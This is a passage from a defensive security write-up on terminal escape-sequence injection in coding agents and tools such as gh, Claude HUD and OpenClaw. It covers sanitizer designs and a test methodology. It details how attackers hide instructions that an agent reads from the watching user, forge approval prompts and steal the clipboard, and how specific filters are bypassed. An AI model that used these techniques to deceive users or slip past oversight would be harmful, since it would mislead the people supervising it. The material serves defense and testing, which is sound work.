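However, OpenClaw's client displays the prompt mainly for risky actions. Its tests show that it automatically allows searches and reads within the working folder but asks before it runs commands, writes files or fetches web pages. An attacker who can forge the prompt therefore defeats the check on the riskiest actions. A "medium" rating is reasonable for the text on the screen, but "high" fits better for anyone who relies on the prompt as their main protection.

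Mondoo lists a related OpenClaw flaw with a high score of 8.2 and serious harm to integrity. In that flaw, conflicting information about a tool's identity could stop the client from asking the user to approve a dangerous tool. The command runs without informed consent in both cases. A missing prompt is worse because the attacker doesn't need the user to do anything, but that hardly justifies rating the harm as serious in one case and limited in the other.

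The client's approval step had failed before. GitLab's *GHSA-7jx5-9fjg-hp4m* (2026) describes a February flaw that let OpenClaw approve some tool calls automatically because it trusted the information that came with them.

### Folder names in Claude HUD

Claude HUD is a Claude Code plugin that adds a status line showing information such as how much of the model's context is in use and which tools are running. The status line also turns the project's name and Git branch into links. Versions up to 0.0.12 built these links from the folder's path and the branch's web address without checking either for control characters.

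An OSC 8 link consists of ESC `]8;;`, the address, ESC `\`, which ends the address, and then the visible text. If the address includes a folder name that contains ESC `\`, the terminal ends the address there and executes any control sequences in the rest of the name.

*CVE-2026-47090* (2026), a write-up of the flaw, demonstrates it with a short Python program that creates the data Claude Code would normally send to the plugin. The folder path in this data contains the two terminating characters, followed by a colour code and some words. The plugin printed the words in red.

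The demonstration is good evidence that the plugin failed to filter the path, but weaker evidence about what happens inside Claude Code, because the plugin ran by itself. Claude Code normally receives the plugin's output and draws the status line, and it might treat colours, links and clipboard commands differently.

If nothing blocks clipboard commands, a status line is unusually useful to an attacker because it refreshes repeatedly and could restore the attacker's text whenever the user copies something else.

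Getting a crafted name onto the victim's computer takes some work. On Linux and macOS, a folder name can contain almost any character, including ESC, so an attacker could send an archive and hope that the user opens Claude Code in the unpacked folder. Windows doesn't allow ESC or a backslash in folder names, and Git doesn't allow either character in branch names. An attacker could also use the address of the remote repository, but cloning a project doesn't copy its author's Git settings, so the attacker would have to supply a complete folder that already contains them.

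The write-up also presents the branch link as a way to steal an API key, but the link would leak a secret only if the repository's address already contained it. In the write-up's example, the address points to the attacker's server and includes a key, which the server receives when the user clicks the link. The plugin doesn't insert the victim's key, so an attacker who wrote the address would learn only that someone clicked, along with ordinary connection details such as the user's IP address.

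The finder reported the flaw on 19 April 2026, and the plugin's developer merged a fix three days later. The new code removes control characters from all displayed values, encodes branch names, and creates links only to local files and `https` addresses. Clicking an `https` link can still send a request to an attacker's server. This is hard to avoid because the feature is meant to link to whatever repository the user has opened.

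MITRE's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* (2026) rates the flaw low under CVSS 4.0 (2.4) and medium under CVSS 3.1 (4.6). Both scores assume the attacker has some access to the victim's machine, although someone who sends a malicious archive needs no account there. Dropping that assumption would raise the CVSS 3.1 score only to 5.0.

The same fix also removed a flaw with a score of 7.8. According to releasealert.dev, an attacker who could change an environment variable on a Windows computer could make Claude HUD run a program of the attacker's choice. That program could do far more damage than a false status line, but the attacker would already need some access to the machine to change the variable, whereas a folder name that falsifies the status line can arrive in a download.

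### Build logs and other text in gh

GitHub Actions is a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Many projects use it to test every pull request, a proposed change that often comes from an outsider. The tests usually run code from the pull request, so its author can make them print almost anything, and GitHub stores the output in a log.

A developer can read that log with `gh run view --log`, or with `--log-failed` for failed steps only. In versions from 1.6.0 up to but not including 2.92.0, both commands passed the log's control sequences to the terminal. Corgea's *GitHub CLI*, which reproduces GitHub's advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-45803, includes a demonstration workflow that prints three such sequences. One changes the window title, another turns text red, and the third sets a title in `screen`, a program that keeps terminal sessions running in the background. According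 to the advisory, setting the `screen` title can lead to command execution.

The workflow writes its escape bytes as `\033`, so, as with the programs Gemini wrote, the raw bytes first appear when it runs.

Version 2.92.0 removes control sequences from these logs. Users of older versions can send the output through `cat -v`, which makes the sequences visible. GitHub (2026) published the advisory on 13 May and lists no patched version for the 1.x series.

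The repair covered workflow logs but not the other outside text that `gh` prints. OSV's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026), published on 6 August, describes the same weakness in commands that display gists (short files shared on GitHub), pull requests, releases and responses from GitHub's API. The weakness also affected cloud development environments, agent skills and agent tasks (jobs that a user gives to a coding agent on GitHub). Version 2.97.0 fixed these commands.

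### The cost of repairing one command at a time

In the twelve weeks between the two advisories, an attacker could have read the description of the log flaw and found that the same sequences worked in a release note or a pull request. Users who had updated to any version from 2.92.0 to 2.96.0 were still exposed, and a scanner that looked only for CVE-2026-45803 would have reported their copies of `gh` as safe.

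The original report probably concerned `gh run view`, and a fix for that command alone is quick to write and test. But the cause was general, because `gh` displays text from many people who have no relationship with the user. Once the developers knew that one command printed such text unfiltered, the next step was to list every other command that prints outside text and test each with a harmless colour code. This takes little work compared with issuing a second advisory and another round of updates.

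A shared function for displaying outside text is safer than a separate fix in every command. New commands that use the function get the same protection, and a test can detect commands that don't use it. `gh` has to remove control sequences from outside text before adding its own colours, because deleting every control sequence just before printing would remove those colours too.

Updates can also take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-64654* lists every `gh` package in that Linux distribution (versions 2.23.0 and 2.46.0) as vulnerable, and classes the flaw as a minor issue in the current stable release. Both versions are also old enough to contain the log flaw, unless Debian has fixed it separately.

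### An agent that runs gh

All the published descriptions of these flaws involve a person running `gh`, and none demonstrates an attack through an agent. The way shell tools work suggests that an agent could still relay the same bytes.

Suppose a maintainer asks a coding agent why the tests for a pull request failed. The agent runs `gh run view` with `--log-failed` through its shell tool. A vulnerable version of `gh` prints the log unchanged, and the agent's harness captures it. The harness returns the log to the model and may also show it to the maintainer. If it shows the log without neutralising control sequences, they take effect in the maintainer's terminal.

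Whoever opened the pull request can exploit both the copy of the log that the model reads and the copy that the terminal displays. The log could contain an instruction for the model and control sequences that erase the instruction from the screen, as in the Trail of Bits tests of Claude Code. The maintainer never chose to open a suspicious log and may not know that the agent ran `gh`.

If an agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own software, updating `gh` on the maintainer's computer doesn't update the copy inside the container. The old copy can still output control sequences, and the harness can still print them to a terminal outside the container.

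Even an updated `gh` needs testing with agents that capture its output. According to GitHub's advisory for the log flaw, the fix cleans text before `gh` writes it to the terminal. Some programs behave differently when they aren't writing directly to a terminal, and the advisory doesn't specify whether `gh` still cleans the text when an agent captures it.

Agent tasks can also carry control sequences in the opposite direction, from an agent on GitHub's servers to a user's local terminal. The agent can produce text that contains control sequences, perhaps because a file it read contained them. If someone later views the task with an old version of `gh`, the program prints that text in their terminal. Here too, the advisory names the affected content but does not describe an attack.

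### Where the scorers count the harm

CVSS 4.0 separates harm to the vulnerable program from harm to other systems. A forged approval prompt or a hijacked clipboard is hard to classify this way because the program prints the bytes, the terminal interprets them, and the user acts on the result.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Harm counted under 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's approval prompt | 4.3 | 5.3 | limited, to OpenClaw's integrity |
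| Claude HUD's links | 4.6 | 2.4 | limited, to the secrecy and integrity of other systems |
| Workflow logs in `gh` | 3.5 | none published | – |
| Other commands in `gh` | 6.7, from Red Hat | 5.3 | limited, to the secrecy and integrity of other systems |

OpenClaw's flaw and the wider `gh` flaw have the same score for different reasons. OpenClaw's scorers counted one kind of harm inside the program, while GitHub counted two kinds outside `gh` and none inside it. Having the same score therefore doesn't mean that the two flaws have the same consequences.

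Red Hat assessed the two `gh` flaws very differently. Its *CVE-2026-45803* scores the log flaw 3.5 because it judges the impact to be limited to what the terminal displays. Its *CVE-2026-64654 github.com/cli/cli* (2026), on the wider flaw, mentions command execution in the title. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-64654* (2026) reproduces Red Hat's score for that flaw, 6.7, which assumes serious harm of all three kinds.

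The wider flaw affects more commands, but CVSS doesn't add points for that. GitHub's advisory for the log flaw also mentions command execution in some terminals, so the two scores differ mainly in whether Red Hat assumed an ordinary terminal or a particularly dangerous one. A company that knows which terminals its employees use can choose the assumption that fits them. If those terminals only allow changes to colours and text, the lower score is more accurate for a person reading logs, but it still understates the risk if the same screen displays an agent's approval prompts.

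## Filters that remove or encode control sequences

An application that prints outside text can delete the control sequences in it, print them as visible characters, let only colour codes through, or run the text on a virtual screen in memory and draw the result. Coding agents use variants of all four designs. The table shows what each design does with `ESC[31mhello` followed by `ESC[0m`, which a terminal displays as a red "hello".

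| Design | What the user sees | What is lost | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sequences | `hello` | the colour, and any sign that a sequence was there | exploit gaps in the rule that finds sequences |
| Show them in caret notation | `^[[31mhello^[[0m` | the colour, and easy reading | fill the screen with clutter |
| Allow colour codes | a red `hello` | links, cursor movement and other functions | hide text with colours or imitate the application's own messages |
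| Draw from a virtual screen | a red `hello` | text that the program overwrote or erased | hide text with colours or by overwriting it |

None of these designs changes the words between the sequences, so a lie in plain text gets through all of them.

### Removing sequences

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent, deletes control sequences from the output of its terminal and code-execution tools before the model reads it. Its developers added this filter to fix an ordinary bug in which models that had read coloured output copied the sequences into the files they wrote. According to a commit message on GitCode, a code-hosting site, the filter replaced an earlier patch in the file tools. When the developers tested it by having the agent list a directory with colours forced on, the model received plain text, and a file written from that text contained no escape bytes.

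The filter is a regular expression, a compact description of the text to find. Its main part looks like this, with the comments shortened:

```
\x1b(?:
    \[[\x30-\x3f]*[\x20-\x2f]*[\x40-\x7e]   # CSI
  | \][\s\S]*?(?:\x07|\x1b\\)               # OSC
  | [PX^_][\s\S]*?(?:\x1b\\)                # other long strings
  | [\x20-\x2f]+[\x30-\x7e]                 # e.g. character sets
  | [\x30-\x7e]                             # two-character commands
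)
```

The CSI line follows the standard's grammar, and the OSC line matches everything up to the nearest bell or String Terminator.

Simpler patterns are common but miss many control sequences. CLI Agent Spec, a set of recommendations for command-line programs that agents use, suggests one that accepts only digits and semicolons in a CSI sequence, then a letter. It misses `ESC[?25l`, which hides the cursor, because of the question mark. It also misses valid sequences whose final byte isn't a letter. pkg.go.dev's *ansi* (2026), the documentation of a shared filtering package, records that developers had independently made the mistake of accepting only letters as final bytes in five parts of the same codebase.

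Mistakes in the OSC part are worse because these sequences can reach the clipboard. The CLI Agent Spec pattern recognises an OSC sequence only if it ends in a bell, so a link or clipboard command that ends in a String Terminator can get through the filter. The pattern in Docs.rs' *hematite-cli 0.9.0*, the source code of another coding agent, has no OSC part, so it deletes colour codes but leaves clipboard commands untouched. Both patterns correctly remove the colour codes from a red "hello", so testing them with that text would not reveal these gaps.

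### How removal can create a sequence

Deleting one sequence can join the text on either side of it into another. Consider this input, with spaces added between the three pieces for legibility:

```
ESC   ESC[31m   [2J
```

No line of Hermes's pattern matches an ESC followed directly by another ESC, so the search skips the first one. The filter then deletes `ESC[31m`, which leaves the first ESC next to `[2J`. The filtered text is `ESC[2J`, the command that clears the screen.

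A sequence with a newline between ESC and `[2J` also gets past the pattern. According to CS50's *console_codes*, a copy of the Linux manual, the Linux console acts on a control character in the middle of a sequence and then continues with the sequence. It would therefore move the cursor down a line and clear the screen.

Hermes returns the filtered text to the model, so the immediate result is only that the model receives a sequence it shouldn't. The same gap in a display filter would let an attacker control the screen. A second pass that deletes every remaining control character except newline and tab closes the gap.

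### Sequences with no end

An OSC sequence can contain text of any length, and an attacker can leave out its terminator. The filter therefore needs a rule for how much to delete.

If Hermes's pattern finds no terminator, it deletes only `ESC]` and leaves the rest visible. If a bell appears 200 lines later, the pattern deletes all 200 lines. The display filter in Docs.rs' *atomcode-tuix 4.23.1*, part of the terminal coding agent AtomCode, deletes everything up to the next bell or escape byte, or to the end of the text if neither appears. Docs.rs' *servo-fetch 0.6.1*, the source of a program that fetches web pages, stops deleting after 4,096 characters.

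If a filter deletes the text after `ESC]` but the model receives an unfiltered copy, an attacker can put `ESC]` in front of an instruction to hide it from the user while the model still reads it. Trail of Bits achieved the same effect in Claude Code with white text. Even if the filter deletes at most 4,096 characters, that is enough to hide an instruction. Deleting only the two opening characters is safer, though it leaves some clutter on the screen.

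A correctly terminated OSC sequence can also contain an instruction, for example in a window title. A filter that deletes the whole sequence hides that text from the user, so the tool must also delete the sequence from the model's copy of the output.

### Output that arrives in pieces

Applications often print a model's answer or a program's output in pieces as it arrives. If one piece ends in ESC and the next begins with `[2J`, neither contains a complete sequence, so Hermes's pattern would leave both unchanged. A terminal that received them in order would clear the screen.

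The file *ansi.rs* in VT Code, another coding agent, has two functions that handle this case differently. One drops the unfinished sequence, turning `text`, ESC and `[31` into `text`. This is safe here, although the final `m` may appear on the screen when the next piece arrives. The other function, which is faster, leaves the string unchanged, so the terminal can complete the sequence. Both results pass VT Code's tests, so a developer who uses the faster function for streamed text gets an unsafe filter that the tests don't catch.

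A better solution is for the filter to remember, between pieces of text, whether a control sequence is still open. In anstream, a library for coloured output, *strip.rs* refers developers to a separate type for text that arrives in pieces.

A quick check meant to save time leaves another gap in VT Code. One function returns text unchanged if it contains no escape byte, but the full filter that it skips also deletes backspaces. A backspace therefore survives unless the text also contains an escape byte, such as the one that begins a colour code. Microsoft's console logger for .NET avoids this kind of mismatch by building its quick check from the full rule, according to a comment in *ConsoleControlCharacterSanitizer.cs*.

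### Replacing every 1b byte

Trail of Bits recommends a much simpler filter, which replaces every `1b` byte with a placeholder. The company says every escape sequence that modern terminals recognise starts with that byte. The filter needs no pattern that could contain mistakes, and it would have stopped all the examples in the company's study.

That reason is wrong for quite a few terminals. Several besides those Leadbeater named accept the 8-bit control characters, which include the short forms `9b` and `9d`. *Supported Terminal Sequences*, published by xterm.js, lists both as supported in version 6.0.0 of that component, which VS Code uses for its terminal panel. Chromium lists both as supported in its terminal component, hterm.

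BASHing data 2's *Beware these characters in a terminal* (2025) tested each of the 64 control characters, 32 of them 8-bit, by printing it between the letters AB and CD in the sakura terminal. Eleven of the 8-bit characters had an effect. Five, including the short form for OSC, hid the characters after them and even the newline. The author reports that 8-bit characters also had an effect in xfce4-terminal but not in xterm.

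An attacker can use short forms of control sequences to get past the `1b` filter. In UTF-8, the short form for OSC is `c2 9d` and the String Terminator is `c2 9c`, so an instruction placed between them contains no `1b` byte for the filter to catch. In sakura, the user should see nothing, while the model receives the instruction.

Replacing the byte `9b` as well would damage ordinary text, because UTF-8 also uses that byte inside multi-byte characters. The Russian letter Л, for example, is `d0 9b`. PuTTY, a program for remote sessions, had a similar bug, described in Launchpad's *Charset-aware handling of C1 ST in OSC sequences* (2021). When a program set the window title to "FÜNF", PuTTY treated the second byte of Ü, `9c`, as the end of the title and printed "NF" on the screen.

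The filter therefore has to decode the bytes into characters first and then remove or replace the characters numbered 80 to 9f. This works only if the filter uses the same encoding as the terminal. Koblinger (2014) found that xterm, Konsole and PuTTY accepted the single byte `9b` when set to the older ISO-8859 encodings, but the UTF-8 form had no effect in any of them.

In GNOME's *Remove C1 support?*, the developer who added support for the 8-bit characters to VTE calls that decision a mistake, partly because it makes filtering harder. The developer adds that hardly any program prints them, because xterm ignores them in UTF-8. Neutralising them therefore barely affects users. For anyone who works with damaged files, showing them is still better than deleting them. *BASHing data 2* reports that they often appear where an encoding conversion has failed, and that they are needed to work out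 the original letters.

VT Code's text filter deliberately leaves the short form for CSI in decoded text, on the grounds that a terminal shouldn't treat it as a command there. xterm doesn't, but VTE does.

### Backspace and carriage return

A carriage return can hide text without any escape sequence. If a tool prints "Run evil.sh first", a carriage return and then "All tests passed.", the second string completely covers the first because they have the same length.

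Many filters keep the carriage return because programs use it to redraw progress bars. AtomCode's strict filter and VT Code's full filter delete backspaces but keep carriage returns. A Rust logging library in the code on Searchfox makes ESC, backspace and the 8-bit characters visible, but not the carriage return. Hermes's pattern leaves backspaces and carriage returns in place, and the servo-fetch filter deletes both.

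Keeping the carriage return can also garble harmless output. One of VT Code's tests uses a progress display that prints "Progress 10%", sends a carriage return to go back to the start of the line, erases the line and prints "Done". The filter deletes the erase command but keeps the carriage return, so a terminal would show "Doneress 10%".

Deleting the carriage return runs the two messages together as "Progress 10%Done". Replacing each carriage return with a newline, unless a newline already follows it, puts the messages on separate lines. This takes more space but hides nothing, and it also reveals "Run evil.sh first".

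### Decoding after the filter

An application that receives JSON has to parse it before filtering the resulting string, because a filter can't neutralise an escape byte that parsing hasn't yet produced.

Later decoding can also undo a filter that makes sequences visible. If the filter writes the escape byte as `\x1b`, a program such as zsh's `echo` may turn it back into the raw byte. Caret notation is safer in this respect because JSON parsers, Python and `echo` all treat `^[` as two ordinary characters.

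### Showing sequences as text

Caret notation writes a control character as a caret followed by the character 64 places later in ASCII. ESC is number 27 and `[` is number 91, so ESC becomes `^[`. A bell becomes `^G` and a carriage return becomes `^M`.

Rehberger published functions for Python and Go that encode output in a form of caret notation. His program `dillma.py` applies the encoding when the user adds the option `-v`. For real applications, Embrace The Red recommends the reverse arrangement, in which encoding is the default and users can turn it off where they need control characters. A minimal version of the idea, not Rehberger's own code, fits in a few lines of Python:

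```
def show(text):
    out = []
    for c in text:
        n = ord(c)
        if c in "\n\t":
            out.append(c)
        elif n < 32 or n == 127:
            out.append("^" + chr(n ^ 64))
        elif 128 <= n <= 159:
            out.append(f"<{n:02x}>")
        else:
            out.append(c)
    return "".join(out)
```

The function processes one character at a time and doesn't need to find where a sequence ends. Missing terminators, nested sequences and text that arrives in pieces therefore don't affect it, as long as the application has decoded the bytes correctly. This makes it the most dependable of the four designs.

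`cat -v` works on bytes, not characters, so it also encodes ordinary accented letters. It prints é as `M-CM-)`, which makes it a poor choice for text in most languages other than English.

When Crush, the terminal agent whose escaping Bagabas wrote, displays tool output, it splits the text into pieces and writes each piece that takes up no space on the screen as a visible code. The tests Hoxha added in *Merge pull request #176 from charmbracelet/escape-sequences* check that a red phrase appears as `\x1b[31mRed Text\x1b[0m`. Crush prints the codes in fainter text, so the user can tell a real escape byte from a source file that contains the four characters `\x1b`.

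The main drawback of spelling out control sequences is clutter. A coloured test report can contain hundreds of them, and few people will read it carefully with all of them visible. Agents can reduce the clutter by asking programs not to print colours. The forum thread *Colors not working on Agent Terminal* explains that the code editor Cursor sets the variable `TERM` to `dumb` for its agent's commands, which indicates that the terminal has no special functions. Programs that respect this setting omit their colours, but an attacker's program can ignore it, so a filter is still necessary.

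### Allowing only colour codes

AtomCode's second filter keeps CSI sequences that end in `m` and deletes the rest. It is meant for text that AtomCode itself writes, such as status lines. According to the code comments, it should not be used for a model's answers, because colour codes can hide text or put a convincing green tick next to a false statement.

The white sentence in Trail of Bits' demonstration uses only colour codes, so this filter would pass it unchanged. Code 8, which makes text invisible, also ends in `m`, and xterm.js supports it. A filter that blocked code 8 and the larger colour palette would still allow code 30, which makes text black and therefore unreadable on a black background. The filter can't determine which colours are safe, because the user's theme sets the background. To display colours in outside text, an application would have to choose the colours itself and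 check their contrast.

AtomCode's filter also has a narrower fault. It copies everything from `ESC[` up to the first possible final byte, then checks only whether that byte is `m`, not the characters in between.

Suppose the text contains `ESC[` followed by `ESC8m`. The first possible final byte is `m`, so the filter keeps the whole string. But a terminal such as xterm.js abandons the first sequence when the second ESC arrives. It then carries out `ESC8`, which returns the cursor to a saved position, and prints the letter m. Sending `ESC7` the same way saves the position beforehand. An attacker could use the pair to print an instruction, move the cursor back and write over it, even though the filter is supposed to allow only colours.

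Accepting only digits, semicolons and colons before the `m` would fix this. Until then, AtomCode limits the danger by requiring outside text to go through the strict filter.

### Drawing from a virtual screen

Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, runs shell commands in a pseudo-terminal, which programs treat as a real terminal. The agent takes snapshots of this terminal's text, colours and cursor position and streams them to the user (Zahavi and Wotherspoon, 2025, *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI*). The feature has been on by default since version 0.9.0, released in October 2025.

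Such a snapshot cannot include clipboard commands or window titles. If the agent draws only what the snapshot contains, those sequences stop at the virtual terminal. Users still see colours and can even run a text editor inside the agent.

OpenAI's Codex CLI used a lighter version of this design in late 2025. Codex CLI's *oai-codex-ansi-escape* (2025) describes functions that convert text containing control sequences into styled lines, which the agent's interface then draws. If the conversion fails, the code logs the error and deliberately crashes. Output that the conversion library rejects could therefore end the user's session.

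A virtual screen applies cursor movement and erasure, so attacks that rely on them still work on the person watching. In the carriage-return example, the snapshot of the screen contains only "All tests passed." If the model receives the program's original output, its input also includes "Run evil.sh first".

A fork of Gemini CLI's core code, which carries a Google copyright notice (2025), keeps several copies of a command's output. The final result has one field for the raw bytes and another for the decoded text, while the display receives either a snapshot or a plain string. The code's definitions don't specify which copy the model reads. They also include a way to run commands without a pseudo-terminal, and the strings this produces would need a separate filter.

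Giving the model the text of the finished screen would prevent overwriting from making the model and the user see different text. It wouldn't help with white text, because the characters are still on the screen. The model would also lose some useful information, such as a warning that a progress bar overwrote.

The design needs much more code than a character-by-character filter, and that code has to cope with hostile input. According to a bug report for go-te, a virtual terminal library, a single 8-bit control character could freeze any application that used the library's standard way of feeding in output.

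### One filter for the model and another for the screen

Hermes's filter cleans what the model reads, and Crush's cleans what the user sees. Neither does the other's job.

Cleaning the model's input stops the model from copying sequences into files or repeating an attacker's sequence in its answer. It also saves tokens and, as CLI Agent Spec points out, prevents stray codes from breaking programs that parse the output. But it doesn't remove hidden instructions. If Hermes's filter processed Trail of Bits' white sentence, it would delete the two colour codes and pass the sentence to the model as plain text. Cleaning the input also has no effect on sequences the model composes itself.

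Filtering the displayed output protects the terminal and makes hidden text visible, but the model still receives the original bytes. It may later write them to a file that someone prints in another terminal.

The model's input comes through a limited number of tools, so filtering each tool's output, as Hermes does, is manageable. Text on the screen comes from more sources, including the model's answers, tool output, error messages, MCP descriptions, file names and the commands shown in approval prompts. LangChain also counts the contents of configuration files as untrusted. One unfiltered source is enough for an attack, since every source writes to the same terminal. For example, an escape sequence in an error message can erase an approval prompt that the application had filtered correctly. An agent therefore needs to pass all outside text through one shared display function, as `gh` does.

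The two filters can produce different text. Deleting the codes from the model's copy would make it harder for an agent to fix a program's colours, because the copy would no longer show which codes the program printed. Caret notation keeps that information without the active bytes, and if the model copies `^[[31m` into a file, the result is a harmless typo.

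## What the cases share and how a security review should test for them

In each of the main cases, a terminal received control sequences that neither the user nor the application's developers had chosen.

| Case | Where the text entered | Who was deceived or harmed | What the terminal had to support | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `dillma.py` with GPT-4o | a file or web page the user wanted summarised | the user, through the screen, links or clipboard | colours for the mild effects, OSC 8 or OSC 52 for the serious ones | an option that shows control characters in caret notation |
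| Gemini's code execution | the output of a program the model wrote | the user, whose prompt data leaked | a DNS lookup after a directory report, as in Apple's Terminal | Apple probably changed Terminal |
| Claude Code 0.2.76 | MCP tool descriptions and results | the user supervising the model | colours, cursor movement and erasure | no documented fix for MCP results |
| OpenClaw | tool titles | the user answering an approval prompt | cursor movement and erasure | OpenClaw cleans titles when it creates and receives them |
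| Claude HUD | folder paths and branch addresses | the user reading the status line | colours, or OSC 52 for the clipboard | the plugin removes control characters and restricts links |
| `gh` | workflow logs, pull requests, releases and other text on GitHub | the person running `gh` | colours and titles; only some terminals allow command execution | `gh` neutralises sequences in logs since 2.92.0 and elsewhere since 2.97.0 |
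| Warp | any printed text | the user, through the clipboard | OSC 52 without asking the user | Warp denies clipboard access by default |
| iTerm2 up to 3.6.9 | a text file | the user, whose Mac ran a program | iTerm2's own messages for SSH sessions | an iTerm2 update, apparently 3.6.10 |

In the first six rows, an application printed text from outside sources as though its own developers had written it. In the last two, the terminal also let printed text do things that only trusted programs should be able to do.

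The same fault also occurs in tools that don't involve a language model. Hex, a package manager for the Elixir programming language, had it until version 2.5.2, according to a GCVE entry of 12 October 2026. Anyone who published a package could put control sequences in its description, and Hex printed them for developers who looked the package up. GCVE also lists powerlevel10k, a theme for the zsh shell. It printed the version number from a project's `package.json` file unfiltered each time it drew the prompt, so entering the project's folder was enough to trigger the fault.

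The attacks depend on the model to different degrees. In the `dillma.py` and Gemini attacks, the model had to help produce the control sequence. In the Claude Code attack, it only had to follow the hidden instruction, and an attack through `gh` needs no model. The terminal matters little for hidden text and false prompts but a great deal for clipboard theft. A test of one model in one terminal can therefore miss most of these cases.

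### Listing the sources and destinations

The reviewer first lists every source of text that the application's developers didn't write: the model's answers, program output, error messages, tool names, tool descriptions, tool results, file names, branch names and old logs. The reviewer then lists every place where the application displays or stores text, such as the main window, approval prompts, the status line, log files and saved conversations. Finally, the reviewer traces the text from each source to every place it can reach and notes where the application decodes and filters it.

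Error messages need their own entry because developers easily overlook them. Moore's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003) describes an Apache web server with code meant to clean its access logs, but which still let escape characters into its error logs. Twenty-three years later, Hex printed text unfiltered, including error responses from its server.

Source code helps with the second list. MITRE rates automated code analysis, which traces data from where it enters a program to where it leaves, as highly effective against this weakness, although it finds only some instances. In Hex, all the affected text passed through two printing functions, so searching for calls to them would have found the commands at risk.

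Stored text is harder to trace because an agent might read a comment through an MCP tool weeks after someone posted it through an ordinary website. Bright Security's *Detecting ANSI Escape Sequence Injection in MCP Servers with DAST* warns that parameter names and tool descriptions don't reveal such paths. The company's scanner first writes a different harmless marker to each input, then reads everything back to see where the markers reappear. It sends real test sequences only along the paths it finds. This order also suits a terminal review, because it keeps escape bytes out of shared databases until the reviewer knows who might print them.

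A path is dangerous only if something at its end interprets control sequences. Red Hat rates two of its products as unaffected by the wider `gh` flaw because they contain the code but never run `gh` or display its output. A log file deserves more suspicion because the application's developers can't control which program a colleague uses to read it.

### Planting markers and reading the bytes

A good marker has a number that identifies its source, a harmless control sequence, and ordinary text on both sides. For source 7, it could be the following, written in Python's escaped form:

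```
"MK07 \x1b]2;probe\x07 end07"
```

If a terminal executed the sequence, it would change the window title to "probe". A title works better than a colour because applications add many colour codes of their own, which a reviewer could mistake for the marker.

The reviewer has to inspect the bytes, since the same text can look different from program to program, as it did in the log that STÖK opened. Sending the application's output straight to a file isn't reliable either, because many programs then change what they print. On Linux, the command `script` runs a program in a pseudo-terminal and records what it prints. Here it records `repohelp`, an invented assistant:

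```
script -q -c 'repohelp "summarise notes.txt"' capture.bin > /dev/null
```

The last part keeps the output away from the reviewer's own terminal. A few lines of Python then find every marker in the recording:

```
import re
data = open("capture.bin", "rb").read()
for m in re.finditer(rb"MK\d\d", data):
    print(data[m.start():m.start() + 40])
```

Python prints these bytes in escaped form, so it is safe to view the result.

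| What Python prints | What happened |
|---|---|
| `MK07 \x1b]2;probe\x07 end07` | the raw sequence got through, which is a failure |
| `MK07 \\x1b]2;probe\\x07 end07` | the output contains only the printable spelling |
| `MK07 ^[]2;probe^G end07` | the application made the sequence visible |
| `MK07  end07` | the application removed the sequence |
| `MK07` without `end07` | a filter may have deleted too much |
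| nothing | the marker never arrived, so the test proves nothing |

The first two rows differ only in their backslashes. Python prints a raw escape byte with one backslash and the printable text `\x1b` with two, so a hurried reviewer could report a failure that didn't happen.

The last row is easy to misread as a pass. The model may have left the marker out of its summary, or the application may have shortened a long result. Full-screen applications can also break up the marker by inserting cursor movements into it when they redraw the window. An additional search of the recording for `]2;probe` catches some of these cases.

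### The test matrix

The reviewer should test the filter alone, then the application with a stub in place of the model, and finally the whole product with the real model. The stub is a small program that returns replies the reviewer has prepared, so the reviewer knows exactly what text the application will receive. It can also record exactly what the application sends.

Each route needs a test in both forms.

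| Route | Raw form | Escaped form |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | the stub's answer contains the escape byte | the stub's answer contains the text `\x1b` |
| Code-produced output | the tool runs a program that prints the escape byte | the tool runs a program that prints the text `\x1b` |
| Relayed output | a file, tool result or error message contains the escape byte | the same source contains the text `\x1b` |

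In the raw column, the application passes if it neutralises the sequence. In the escaped column, the text should stay printable. If a raw byte comes out instead, the application has decoded the text somewhere, and the reviewer should find where. The tests should include other spellings of the escape character that the application decodes, especially `\u001b` in anything that handles JSON.

These six tests apply to four kinds of use, which makes 24 combinations:

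- **Interactive.** `script` records the application as a user would see it, including approval prompts and the status line.
- **Piped.** Another program receives the output. It may still reach a terminal, since OSV's entry on the `gh` log flaw covers text sent to the user's chosen pager, a program that displays long text one screen at a time.
- **Logged.** The reviewer reads the bytes of the log file itself. tracing-subscriber, a logging library for the Rust language, escapes control characters since version 0.3.20 when it writes to places that someone may print in a terminal, according to GCVE.
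- **Streamed.** The stub sends its answer in pieces. A five-byte colour code has four points where a break can fall, which gives $2^4 = 16$ ways to divide it, and a test can try them all.

A test program can feed bytes to the filter and check the output without running a model or an application, and the same bytes will always give the same output. Unicode has 65 control characters, so the program can try every one, then every gap described in the previous section. If the filter deletes sequences, the program should also run the output through the filter a second time. Any change on the second pass means the first pass left something behind or created a new sequence.

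MITRE rates neutralising a model's output before it reaches the terminal as highly effective. Its entry gives carriage return as an example of whitespace a filter might allow, but a carriage return can hide text without an escape byte. A reviewer should report a filter that allows carriage returns as a finding, unless the application handles them safely elsewhere. MITRE also advises developers to decode input fully before checking it, and never to decode it twice.

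### How many runs a model test needs

Tests with the real model require repetition, because the same prompt can produce different answers. If each run independently lets a raw sequence through with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

AVID's raw-form tests had 58 results each. For 58 clean runs, $p$ is 5.03%, so a model that passed all of them might still write a raw sequence in about one reply out of 20.

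| Highest rate the test should allow | Clean runs needed | Attacker's chance of success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

The formula assumes independent runs of the same test, so repetition proves little at a temperature of zero.

Running 59 different prompts once each can miss a flaw that only one of them triggers. Suppose one prompt works half the time and the others never do. The average success rate is below 1%, and a single pass through the list has a 50% chance of missing the flaw. An attacker who knows which prompt works will use only that one. Testers learn more by choosing ten wordings that represent different attacks, such as composing a control sequence or repeating one from a file, and running each 59 times.

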